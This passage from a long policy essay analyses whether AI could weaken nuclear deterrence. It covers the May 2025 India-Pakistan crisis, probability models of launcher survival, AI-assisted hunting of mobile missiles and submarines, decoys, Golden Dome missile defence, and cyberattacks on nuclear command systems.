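| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks, including strikes on airbases |

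The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives an early account of the last of these crises. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, two of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province, and avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. After two nights of drone attacks, Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and India hit at least eleven military sites. One was Nur Khan airbase, which shares a military compound with the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations but is more than a kilometre from its offices. On the morning of 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defence minister denied that there was one. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

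Fewer than 200 people died. Both governments kept to some important limits. There is no evidence that either sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and their ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, without trying to hold new territory. But they sometimes misunderstood each other's moves. Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attack, so many Pakistanis saw India's reply as fresh aggression. By the last night, according to the Stimson Center, neither side could have been sure whose turn it was. American diplomats played a major part in ending the fighting.

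For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. She concluded that both sides had thought they could control escalation, which made them more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. Indian leaders believe they proved there is room for conventional attacks below the nuclear threshold. Pakistan denies this, and its policy is to close that room by threatening to answer a large conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Each side therefore came away thinking its own approach had worked, and one interviewee warned that the next confrontation "will not start from zero".

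These conflicts show that nuclear weapons do not prevent all fighting between states that have them, and that the fighting can stop well short of nuclear use. They are weaker evidence about hegemonic war, because the stakes were smaller and the United States could press the two sides to stop in both crises. In a war between the United States and China, there would be no stronger outside power to do that.

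### Whether the causes compete or combine

Mueller called the postwar peace "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. If he was right, nuclear deterrence may have been sufficient to prevent a hegemonic war without being necessary.

The strongest evidence that peace did not require nuclear deterrence comes from the years before 1949, when the United States did not attack a Soviet Union that had no bomb. Later years are harder to judge because nuclear weapons restrained American officials but also gave them much of their motive for preventive war, and a world without the bomb would have lacked both the restraint and the motive.

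Nuclear weapons could also have greatly reduced the risk of war even if peace was likely without them. Suppose the chance of a third world war during the Cold War would have been 20 percent without nuclear weapons and was 2 percent with them. The weapons would then have removed nine-tenths of the risk. Mueller's arguments are good reasons to think that the risk without nuclear weapons was low, but they do not show that it was close to zero, and Jervis's point about quick victories is a good reason to think it was not.

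Whether nuclear weapons are sufficient to keep the peace is harder to establish. The best test would be two nuclear-armed rivals with few other reasons for peace. India and Pakistan come fairly close, since they share a border, trade little and have a bitter territorial dispute. They have not fought a full-scale war since their 1998 nuclear tests, but they also fought none in the 27 years before those tests, and Pakistan had no usable bomb for much of that time.

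Several causes probably combine to keep the peace, and their relative strength has changed since the Cold War. Trade restrains the United States and China more than it restrained the United States and the Soviet Union. But the memory of world war is fainter, the American economic lead is smaller, and China is openly dissatisfied over Taiwan. The threat of nuclear retaliation may therefore matter more to peace now than it did for most of the Cold War.

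## Calculations of whether nuclear launchers survive attack and what AI changes

How much retaliation a country can threaten depends on how many of its launchers would survive a first strike. Analysts usually start with a single launcher. To destroy it, the attacker has to know where it is when the warhead arrives, the missile has to work, and the warhead has to explode close enough. If the chances of these are 95, 90 and 98 percent, the chance of destroying the launcher is their product, about 84 percent.

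A second warhead raises the chance of destroying the launcher to 94 percent, because it may hit if the first fails or misses. But hiding a launcher helps protect it even from an attacker with many warheads, because they will all miss if the attacker has the wrong location. No number of warheads can therefore raise the chance above 95 percent.

### The arithmetic of destroying everything

A very good chance of destroying each launcher can still be a poor chance of destroying them all. These are the figures for a country with 100 launchers:

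| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column is the first raised to the 100th power. In the earlier bargaining example, the dominant power attacked only if it was more than 92 percent confident of escaping retaliation. If any surviving launcher would fire, the attacker would need about a 99.92 percent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers to be that confident. Building more launchers also helps the defender. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker would wipe out a force of 20 about 82 percent of the time, but a force of 500 less than 1 percent of the time.

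These calculations assume that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. That is a strong assumption, because an attacker would use the same plan, satellites and guidance software against all of them, and one flaw could spare many launchers. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher if the plan is sound, but there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that spares a whole group. The chance of destroying every launcher then falls from 90 to 81 percent.

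Shared causes can also make an attack look better. A plan that destroys all 100 launchers 95 percent of the time and none of them the other 5 percent leaves five survivors on average, the same as in the first row of the table. But its chance of destroying every launcher is 95 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in that row. The average number of survivors is therefore a poor measure of the risk an attacker is taking.

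Leitenberg's (2026) study of American counterforce lists reliability, accuracy and bias, fratricide and timing among the constraints on such attacks. Several of these could affect many warheads at once. Bias is a consistent error in one direction rather than random scatter. The United States tests its land-based missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, so an error that appears only on Arctic routes might go unnoticed until a real attack. Fratricide happens when one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Timing could matter most, because if the enemy launches on warning, the attacker's warheads will hit empty silos.

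### Silos and accuracy

A silo's survival depends mainly on how close the warhead lands. The standard formula for the chance of destroying it is 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²), where r is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and m is the median miss distance. If r is 200 metres and half of all warheads land within 200 metres, the chance is 50 percent. If half land within 100 metres, it is 94 percent. Raising the yield instead would require eight times as much to get the same improvement, because r grows with the cube root of the yield.

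The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that better accuracy threatens deterrence. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's forces at peacetime readiness. They found that the attack would have a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon, though they acknowledged that success in a real war would be far from guaranteed.

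Lieber and Press (2017) extended the argument to other countries in *The New Era of Counterforce*. They argued that accurate weapons had undercut hardening and that remote sensing had undercut concealment, the two main ways states had protected their arsenals. The table gives their estimates of the chance that one American warhead would destroy a hardened silo. The last column applies those estimates to an attack on 100 silos with two warheads each, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others.

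| Type of missile | Chance per warhead | Silos left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, 1985 | 54% | 21 |
| Land-based, 2017 | 74% | 7 |
| Submarine-launched, 1985 | 9% | 83 |
| Submarine-launched, 2017 | 80% | 4 |

The change in submarine-launched missiles matters most. In 1985 they were nearly useless against silos. Now they are at least as good as land-based missiles and can be fired from much closer, which gives the victim less warning. But even with three of the 2017 warheads aimed at each of 100 silos, the attacker would destroy them all only 45 percent of the time. Against the roughly 320 silos in China's new fields, the same attack would use 960 warheads and still leave at least one silo intact 92 percent of the time, though a surviving silo might not contain a missile.

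The 2006 calculation depends heavily on surprise. A Russian government that expected an attack would send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles out of their bases, and might launch on warning. Even writers who share Lieber and Press's concern, such as Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, consider several of their assumptions optimistic. The calculation also assumes the target stays fixed, but governments respond to new threats, as China did by building silos and mobile launchers. The 2017 argument is much better supported for hardening than for concealment. Anyone can calculate the threat to hardened launchers using published missile accuracy, but no formula gives the chance of finding a launcher that a government is trying to hide.

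The vulnerability of launchers also differs greatly between rivalries. Lieber and Press (2016) suggested that mutual destruction may be a fact in some nuclear relationships but not others. The United States might hope to find all of a small country's launchers, but Russia has hundreds spread over a vast territory.

### Finding mobile missiles

An attacker has to destroy a mobile launcher before it moves too far from where a sensor last detected it. The delay between detection and impact includes the time since the last satellite pass, the time needed to recognise the launcher and order an attack, and the weapon's flight time. Suppose the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres of where it explodes.

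| Total delay | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 560 km² | 20 |
| 60 minutes | 5,000 km² | 180 |

With a 20-minute delay, attacking 100 launchers would take about 2,000 warheads, more than half of the American stockpile. Roads and terrain would reduce this number by limiting where a heavy truck can go. The delay matters so much because the area a launcher could have reached grows with the square of the delay.

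AI can shorten the middle part of the delay because software can search radar and optical images far faster than human analysts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a Texas National Security Review article, describes how drones could watch launchers continuously while algorithms combine data from many sources in near real time. More satellites would shorten the time between images, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. But a missile would still take ten or thirty minutes to arrive, so the attacker would need weapons already close by or weapons that could receive a new aim point in flight.

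Recognising launchers is also difficult because ordinary trucks far outnumber them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 other heavy vehicles, and the software recognises 99 percent of launchers while mistaking 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It will miss one launcher and flag the other 99 along with about 1,000 ordinary trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in eleven is a launcher. Repeated images would remove many of these mistakes, but if the software mistakes a good decoy for a launcher once, it will probably do so again.

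An attacker might avoid having to track mobile missiles by striking in peacetime. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile missiles in known garrisons, where they are as easy to find as silos and much easier to destroy. Tracking matters only after the defender has raised its alert level and sent the missiles out. AI would therefore contribute least to a surprise attack, which is already the most promising kind of attack on mobile missiles. Defenders could respond by keeping more launchers on the road or by building tunnels and decoys, which Pimpale thinks they could do relatively quickly.

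### Listening for submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel a long way, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, but the submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo.

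Modern missile submarines make very little noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of how well American sensors could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit from the East China Sea. A large array on the seabed might detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, while an array towed behind a ship might detect it at 1 to 6 kilometres. The ranges vary widely because depth, temperature, the seabed and passing ships all affect how sound travels.

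Navies already use AI to interpret these sounds. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar at the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) compared AI processing of sonar data with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

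AI can extract information from sonar data that older software missed, but only if the sensor picked it up. A sonar records the submarine's sound mixed with the noise of the sea. If the submarine is so quiet that the recording would be practically the same without it, no algorithm can determine whether it is there. Longer recordings let software average out some of the noise. But with simple averaging, a signal a tenth as strong takes about 100 times as long to detect, and by then the submarine has moved and the sea has changed.

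Greater sensitivity also brings more false alarms. A search of a large area may involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. If the software makes a million decisions an hour and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000, it produces ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day. The hunter has to investigate them or raise the detection threshold and miss quiet submarines. When false alarms are too frequent, software that links detections into tracks can fail even with unlimited computing power, because it starts following submarines that do not exist.

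### How long a search would take

Stefanick works through an example that favours the hunter. Five Chinese or Russian submarines each patrol a known area of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each area. Every hunter travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. There are no false alarms, and nobody tries to stop the hunters. If the targets stayed still, each pair of hunters would need 63 days to search its whole area.

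Moving submarines take longer to find because they may enter water that the hunters have already searched. In a random search, the chance of having found a particular submarine after t days is 1 − e^(−t/63). After 63 days, the chance is 63 percent for each submarine and 10 percent for all five. Reaching 95 percent for each submarine takes about 190 days. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, so the same search would take years.

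If AI doubled the detection range, these times would halve. If it increased the range tenfold, to 100 kilometres, each submarine would be 95 percent likely to be found within about 19 days. Even then, the hunters would need to keep track of the first submarine while they looked for the fifth, since a disarming strike has to destroy them all at about the same time.

A hunter also exposes itself while it searches. If it would take 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take 20 days on average to find the hunter, the defender finds the hunter first three-quarters of the time. China and Russia keep their missile submarines near home, where they can use seabed sensors, aircraft and mines against hunters. China is building a sensor network, and *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes its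 five layers, which reach from the seabed to space. The network threatens American submarines, as Graham and Singer argue, but it would also protect China's own missile submarines from American hunters.

Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them for the next 20 years and beyond. This is less reassuring for China than for the United States. China has few missile submarines, so finding even one near its base would expose a large share of the force, and an adversary that follows a submarine out of port doesn't have to search for it at sea. The United States followed Soviet submarines this way during the Cold War, when its own were much quieter. Stefanick thinks it is very unlikely to regain so large an advantage over China and Russia, and he quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who doubted in 2018 that the United States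 could reliably find Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun.

### Whether many weak sensors could expose the sea

Other researchers are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues argue in *Transparent Oceans?* that it may be impossible to counter future detection methods. Stupples, an engineering professor in London, thinks AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines few places to hide. A 2025 Chinese study, reported by Chen in the South China Morning Post, suggested that AI could make it nearly impossible for submarines to survive in a future naval war. But that study came from a helicopter research institute, and hunting a submarine already close to a fleet is much easier than finding one somewhere in an ocean.

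The best reason for their concern is that many weak sensors can be powerful together. One microphone might pick up a sound too faint to identify, but a hundred microphones that are each slightly more likely to register something when a submarine passes could provide good evidence. This works only if the microphones' errors are mostly independent and their data reaches a common computer.

Getting the data to a common computer is the main obstacle underwater. Bruce Jones and David Victor address it in *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, September 2026), which concludes that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", the networks of connected devices that find and attack targets on land and in the air. Radio barely penetrates seawater. Sound carries little data, and a device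 that uses it can give away its position. Cables avoid both problems, but a navy cannot lay them across an ocean or easily protect them in an enemy's waters. Sensors wired to shore are therefore most useful near home and in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

Brookings qualifies its finding with "for now", and the finding is not fully independent of Stefanick's work, since he is also a fellow there. Sanchez separately reached a similar conclusion. The sea may also be getting harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found in simulations that warming is shrinking the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

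### What faster research might build

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June, looks beyond today's sensors. He argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because of cost, not because anything makes it physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several huge projects at once:

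- **Radar satellites** that watch the whole world almost continuously, following mobile launchers and looking for the surface wakes of submarines. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a system in 2028.
- **Laser satellites** that look for submarines up to 200 metres down, in clear weather.
- **Underwater drones** that follow a submarine after a satellite has found it.
- **More accurate warheads** with small yields. Pimpale estimates that an attack using them might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to consider it.

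He would add missile defences to deal with the survivors. He estimates that getting from a sufficient AI lead to a working capability would take two to five years.

Pimpale's argument about cost is plausible but probably too strong. Research and administration made up about 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two launch companies whose accounts he examined. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. Cheaper components would help, but factories, fuel and launches would still cost money.

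His forecast for software may be too slow. He expected AI to complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He notes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Developers of submarine detection, for example, would need to observe real wakes in many kinds of sea, including wakes from the enemy's newest submarines.

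Pimpale and Stefanick disagree most about whether more spending could make submarines at sea detectable. Radar can detect the wake of a fast, shallow submarine, but detection is much less likely if the submarine is deep and slow or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually deep and slow, so more satellites would only take more pictures of a surface that might show no wake.

Laser light does reach below the surface, so more satellites with lasers would help. But clouds block it, and they cover the Taiwan Strait, for example, between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the time. Anything else about 10 metres across would produce a false contact. By Stefanick's figures, a satellite would need about 2,000 pulses a second to detect a submarine along its path. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres wide, the satellite would search only about 250 square kilometres an hour, little more than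 one attack submarine does in his search example. Wider coverage would take more power or many more satellites.

Magnetic sensors have a shorter range and can detect a submarine from about 1 kilometre away. The magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could reach 6 kilometres.

Underwater drones would have to keep up with a submarine quietly for weeks on limited energy. Stefanick calculated that handing over a trail from drone to drone across 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 100,000 drones, one every 10 kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. This assumes that drones could communicate over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous. If AI made drones extremely cheap, this number might no longer be absurd, but the signals they exchanged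 could still warn the submarine.

Progress on underwater drones has been slow so far. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that the US Navy's largest underwater drone, the Orca, is about five years late. Pimpale regards drones' limited ability to navigate and make decisions alone as their main limitation. Better AI would improve that ability more than it would improve batteries and communication.

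Cost therefore seems to be the main obstacle to watching mobile launchers, and Pimpale's case is fairly strong for them. For submarines in deep water, the main obstacle is the weakness of the signal. Faster research might lead to a better signal to look for, and the speed of recent AI progress is a reason not to rule that out. But Pimpale's case relies on known technologies, which do not seem good enough to find submarines in deep water.

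### AI that helps launchers hide

The side that is hiding can use AI too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI will strengthen deception as well as detection, so war need not become transparent.

A government that learns how its rival's recognition software works can design decoys to fool it. It can also use AI to coordinate false evidence, so that a dummy launcher has the right heat, radio traffic and tyre tracks. For submarines, TechRadar's *Could AI soon make dozens of billion-dollar nuclear stealth attack submarines more expensive and obsolete?* lists noise that imitates natural sounds, drones that create diversions, and cyberattacks that corrupt the detection software. Russia already advertises the Surrogat, a drone that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. The defender needs little intelligence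 about the enemy to build such a decoy, because it can record its own submarine.

Decoys give the defender an advantage when the attacker must destroy every launcher, because they only have to work some of the time. Suppose a country has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys that the attacker cannot tell apart. The attacker has to strike all 1,000 with enough warheads to be confident of destroying each one. If its software correctly dismisses 90 percent of the decoys, the attacker still has to hit the other 90, and if the software wrongly dismisses two real launchers, both survive.

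*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a related contest, between governments that build nuclear weapons secretly and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that try to detect them. P is a score for the ability to evade detection, D is a score for the ability to detect, and the balance is P − D. It starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which means detection has a clear advantage. If AI raised P to 65 while D rose only to 60, the balance would become +5 and a secret programme would be more likely than not to escape detection.

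In the model, P rises quickly and smoothly, then levels off, because commercial AI keeps improving even if no one intends it to help with weapons. D rises in occasional jumps, because governments and international agencies tend to improve detection only after a crisis. Allison and Herzog chose starting scores that roughly represent the current balance, and they intend the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. Its main result is that uncertainty about who is ahead grows over time.

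The model applies only partly to launchers. A military that hunts submarines has a large budget and can adopt commercial AI as fast as its rival can, so detection might not lag in the same way. But a nuclear deterrent can lose most of its launchers and still work, whereas a secret weapons programme fails if any important part of it is discovered. This second difference favours concealment, and it makes Geist's argument more convincing for an arsenal of hundreds of launchers than for a few submarines, where one detection removes a large part of the force.

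### What an attacker could know without a test

Even a system that worked would be hard to trust, because confirming a very low failure rate takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, engineers need about 300 realistic trials in a row without a failure. To confirm the 99.92 percent success rate per launcher in the earlier example, they would need about 3,600. No country can hold thousands of realistic trials against another country's hidden launchers.

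An attacker could still test some parts of its attack by firing missiles at practice targets and tracking both its own submarines and the enemy's. Months of successful tracking would be real evidence. But in a crisis, the enemy might use decoys, jammers and routes that it had never shown in peacetime. The attacker would also have to be sure how many launchers existed. If it tracked 100 perfectly and the enemy had 103, it would see no errors until the other three fired.

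AI could simulate millions of versions of an attack and would be good at finding flaws in the plan. But if every simulation assumed the wrong number of launchers or the wrong sound for a new submarine, running more of them would only make the attacker more confident in the mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the difficulty of validating AI systems is already an important obstacle to the American military adopting them.

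The same article warns that people often overestimate a technology early in its life and underestimate it later. These misjudgments matter because deterrence depends on whether leaders believe launchers would survive an attack. A cautious leader might refuse to rely on tracking that was nearly perfect, while a less cautious one might trust a display that appeared to show every enemy launcher without asking how many it had missed.

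## Missile defence and command networks with AI

An attacker whose first strike misses a few launchers can still try to escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles those launchers fire or by stopping the order to fire from reaching them. Neither is likely to work well against an intact force, but a first strike makes both easier.

### Why defence works best after a first strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each. Each launcher has a 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, and a warhead launched by a survivor has a 20 percent chance of getting past the attacker's interceptors. On average, five launchers survive and one warhead arrives. Each of the 100 warheads has a 1 percent chance of arriving, so the chance that none does is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. Without interceptors, that chance would be 0.6 percent. With interceptors but no first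 strike, about 20 warheads would arrive.

A defence may also stop a larger share of a small attack than of a large one. For example, if a defender has 100 interceptors that each hit half the time, it can fire one at each of 100 warheads, and 50 will get through on average. Against five warheads, it can fire four at each, stop about 94 percent of them and still have 80 interceptors left. Forces that survived a first strike would probably also fire at different times, with damaged communications and no chance to coordinate their decoys.

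A 37 percent chance of escaping retaliation is far below the 92 percent that the dominant power needed in the earlier bargaining example. To reach 92 percent, the interceptors would have to stop more than 98 percent of the surviving warheads. If each missile carries five warheads, the chance that none arrives falls from 37 percent to about 3 percent.

### From the 1972 treaty to Golden Dome

A rival can therefore see a defence too weak to stop a full attack as part of a plan for a first strike. This fear was a main reason for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut the limit to one site. Both countries left most of their cities undefended so that neither would have to keep adding missiles to maintain its threat of retaliation.

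In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to protect the whole country from missiles. Its best-known design, Brilliant Pebbles, called for thousands of small satellites that would ram missiles as they climbed. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) describes the Soviet plan for an "asymmetric response". Moscow would attack the satellites and build more warheads, cheap dummy missiles and missiles whose engines burned out sooner, rather than copy the shield. Chinese officials reportedly intended to do the same. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, and in 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build a small defence against countries such as North Korea.

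President Trump's executive order of January 2025 revived the larger ambition of defending against missiles from Russia and China as well as from smaller states. The Pentagon's first goal for the programme, Golden Dome, is narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, said in September that the priority was defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. He expects to finish a first stage, using existing systems, by 2028 and a second, with new technology, by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

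Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would carry out the executive order. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says outside analysts do not understand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it, so nobody outside the Pentagon can check his figure.

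Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to pass the bill that would have provided another $18 billion. In November the programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money from the 2026 budget (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

Russia and China have been preparing for such defences for years. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists Russian weapons meant to get around them, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic gliders. Russia's new Sarmat missile may be able to approach over the South Pole, where the United States has fewer sensors. China has added silos and mobile missiles. Most of these projects began before Golden Dome, so they are better evidence of how both countries respond to missile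 defence in general than of how they are responding to Golden Dome.

### Where AI could help

Golden Dome depends heavily on software. Its first large tests checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). AI could help with three tasks:

- **Tracking.** Software can combine readings from many radars and satellites into one path for each object, and do it faster than people can.
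- **Telling warheads from decoys.** Suppose each missile releases 20 decoys with its warhead, and AI correctly dismisses 90 percent of them. After a first strike that leaves five missiles, 15 objects would still look like warheads, and 100 interceptors could easily deal with them. Against all 100 missiles, 300 objects would remain.
- **Assigning interceptors.** Firing four interceptors at once at each warhead uses four. If software can judge quickly whether each shot has hit, the defender can fire one at a time and will need just under two on average for the same result.

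The second and third of these would help most against a small retaliatory strike, when the defender has enough interceptors for every incoming missile and time to fire again.

Physics also limits what AI can do against decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The country that fires the missile can put the warhead inside a balloon too. AI might detect a slight difference in temperature or movement, but, as with sonar, only if the sensors record it. The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last minute or so of flight, and an interceptor used that late can protect only a small area.

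A defender can avoid most decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, but this requires interceptors in space and leaves only a few minutes. Stein and colleagues assume that China's silo-based missiles burn for about 190 seconds. If the defender needs 45 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 145 seconds to reach the missile. If automation cut the delay to 15 seconds, the interceptor would have 175 seconds. The area that one satellite can cover grows roughly with the square of this time, so the defender would need about 31 percent fewer satellites.

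China could more than cancel that gain by building missiles that burned out in 100 seconds, though they would probably carry less. The automated system would then have only 85 seconds, and the defender would need nearly three times as many satellites as before it automated. Stein and colleagues also point out that the automated system's 15-second delay leaves practically no time for a human decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

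### Why another warhead usually costs less than stopping it

Nitze, as an adviser to Reagan, proposed that adding to a missile defence should cost less than the enemy would have to spend to overcome the addition. Defences have usually failed this test. An attacker can aim an extra warhead anywhere, while the defender has to cover every likely target and usually fires more than one interceptor at each warhead. Decoys increase the difference in cost.

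Interceptors in space also keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are out of position to hit a given missile. The budget office's system would need 7,800 armed satellites to engage ten missiles at once. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, and this layer would cost $743 billion over twenty years. That is about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale predicts, the figure would still be more than $7 billion, many times the price of a long-range missile.

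The satellites would also be easy targets. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at about one-fortieth of the cost. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the weapons in that study, so the attacker's cost advantage may be smaller.

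The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles would pass the cost test. They assumed it would have 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 before the missile released all its warheads. Stein and colleagues used data from a space rocket based on the same missile and concluded that the engines burn for only about 250 seconds and that the whole period for interception is less than 360 seconds. Most of the warheads would already have been released by 600 seconds.

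But comparisons of this kind usually assume that the extra warheads survive to be launched. Suppose, with invented prices, that a missile costs $100 million and that stopping its warhead takes four interceptors at $75 million each. The defence then costs three times as much as the missile. But if a first strike would destroy 95 percent of launchers, the country building missiles has to buy 20 to have one more survive. That costs $2 billion, while the interceptors still cost $300 million. A good counterforce capability can therefore make missile defence affordable, at least with ground-based interceptors.

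A state can still make retaliation more likely by adding launchers, but it needs many of them. In the example at the start of this section, the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation falls from 37 to 5 percent if the other side has 300 launchers instead of 100.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

In the survival calculations, each launcher had its own chance of escaping. But if the order to fire cannot reach the surviving launchers, none of them can retaliate.

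Nuclear command runs on many systems, which makes it harder to shut down completely. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. If there were five independent ways to send an order, and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of blocking each, the attacker would block all five only 59 percent of the time. But many ordinary military networks and sensors feed information into the nuclear ones, and in some other countries the two are even less separate. Systems that seem independent may also share a supplier, a power source or software.

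Governments already use cyberattacks alongside military force. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that the United States has acknowledged doing so in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. AI can speed up the search for weaknesses in software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) cites a September report by the AI company Anthropic with evidence that states and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations. None of this shows that AI could defeat a nuclear command system. Iran and Venezuela had no nuclear weapons, and defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses that attackers look for.

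But even an imperfect cyberattack could matter when combined with the other methods. In the interception example, at least one warhead arrives 63 percent of the time. If the attacker also had an 87 percent chance of blocking the order to fire, the risk of retaliation would fall to about 8 percent, the threshold in the bargaining example. An attacker that relied on destroying launchers alone would need a success rate of 99.92 percent against each one. With all three methods, it would need only a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, an 80 percent chance of intercepting each warhead and an 87 percent chance of blocking the order.

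This is probably the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, because no single technology has to be nearly perfect. But all three methods would have to work on the same day, the first time anyone tried them together. The cyberattack would be the hardest to trust. A realistic test might reveal it, a routine software update might disable it without the attacker's knowledge, and the victim might have a backup that the attacker had not found.

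Some people would use such an attack anyway. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so real leaders would probably be more cautious.

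An intrusion could also start a war that nobody planned. A government that found foreign software in its warning network could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to attack. It might also mistake an attack on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces for an attack on its nuclear forces. China could make the same mistake in a war over Taiwan if its DF-26 missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, were attacked.

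### How a threatened state might respond

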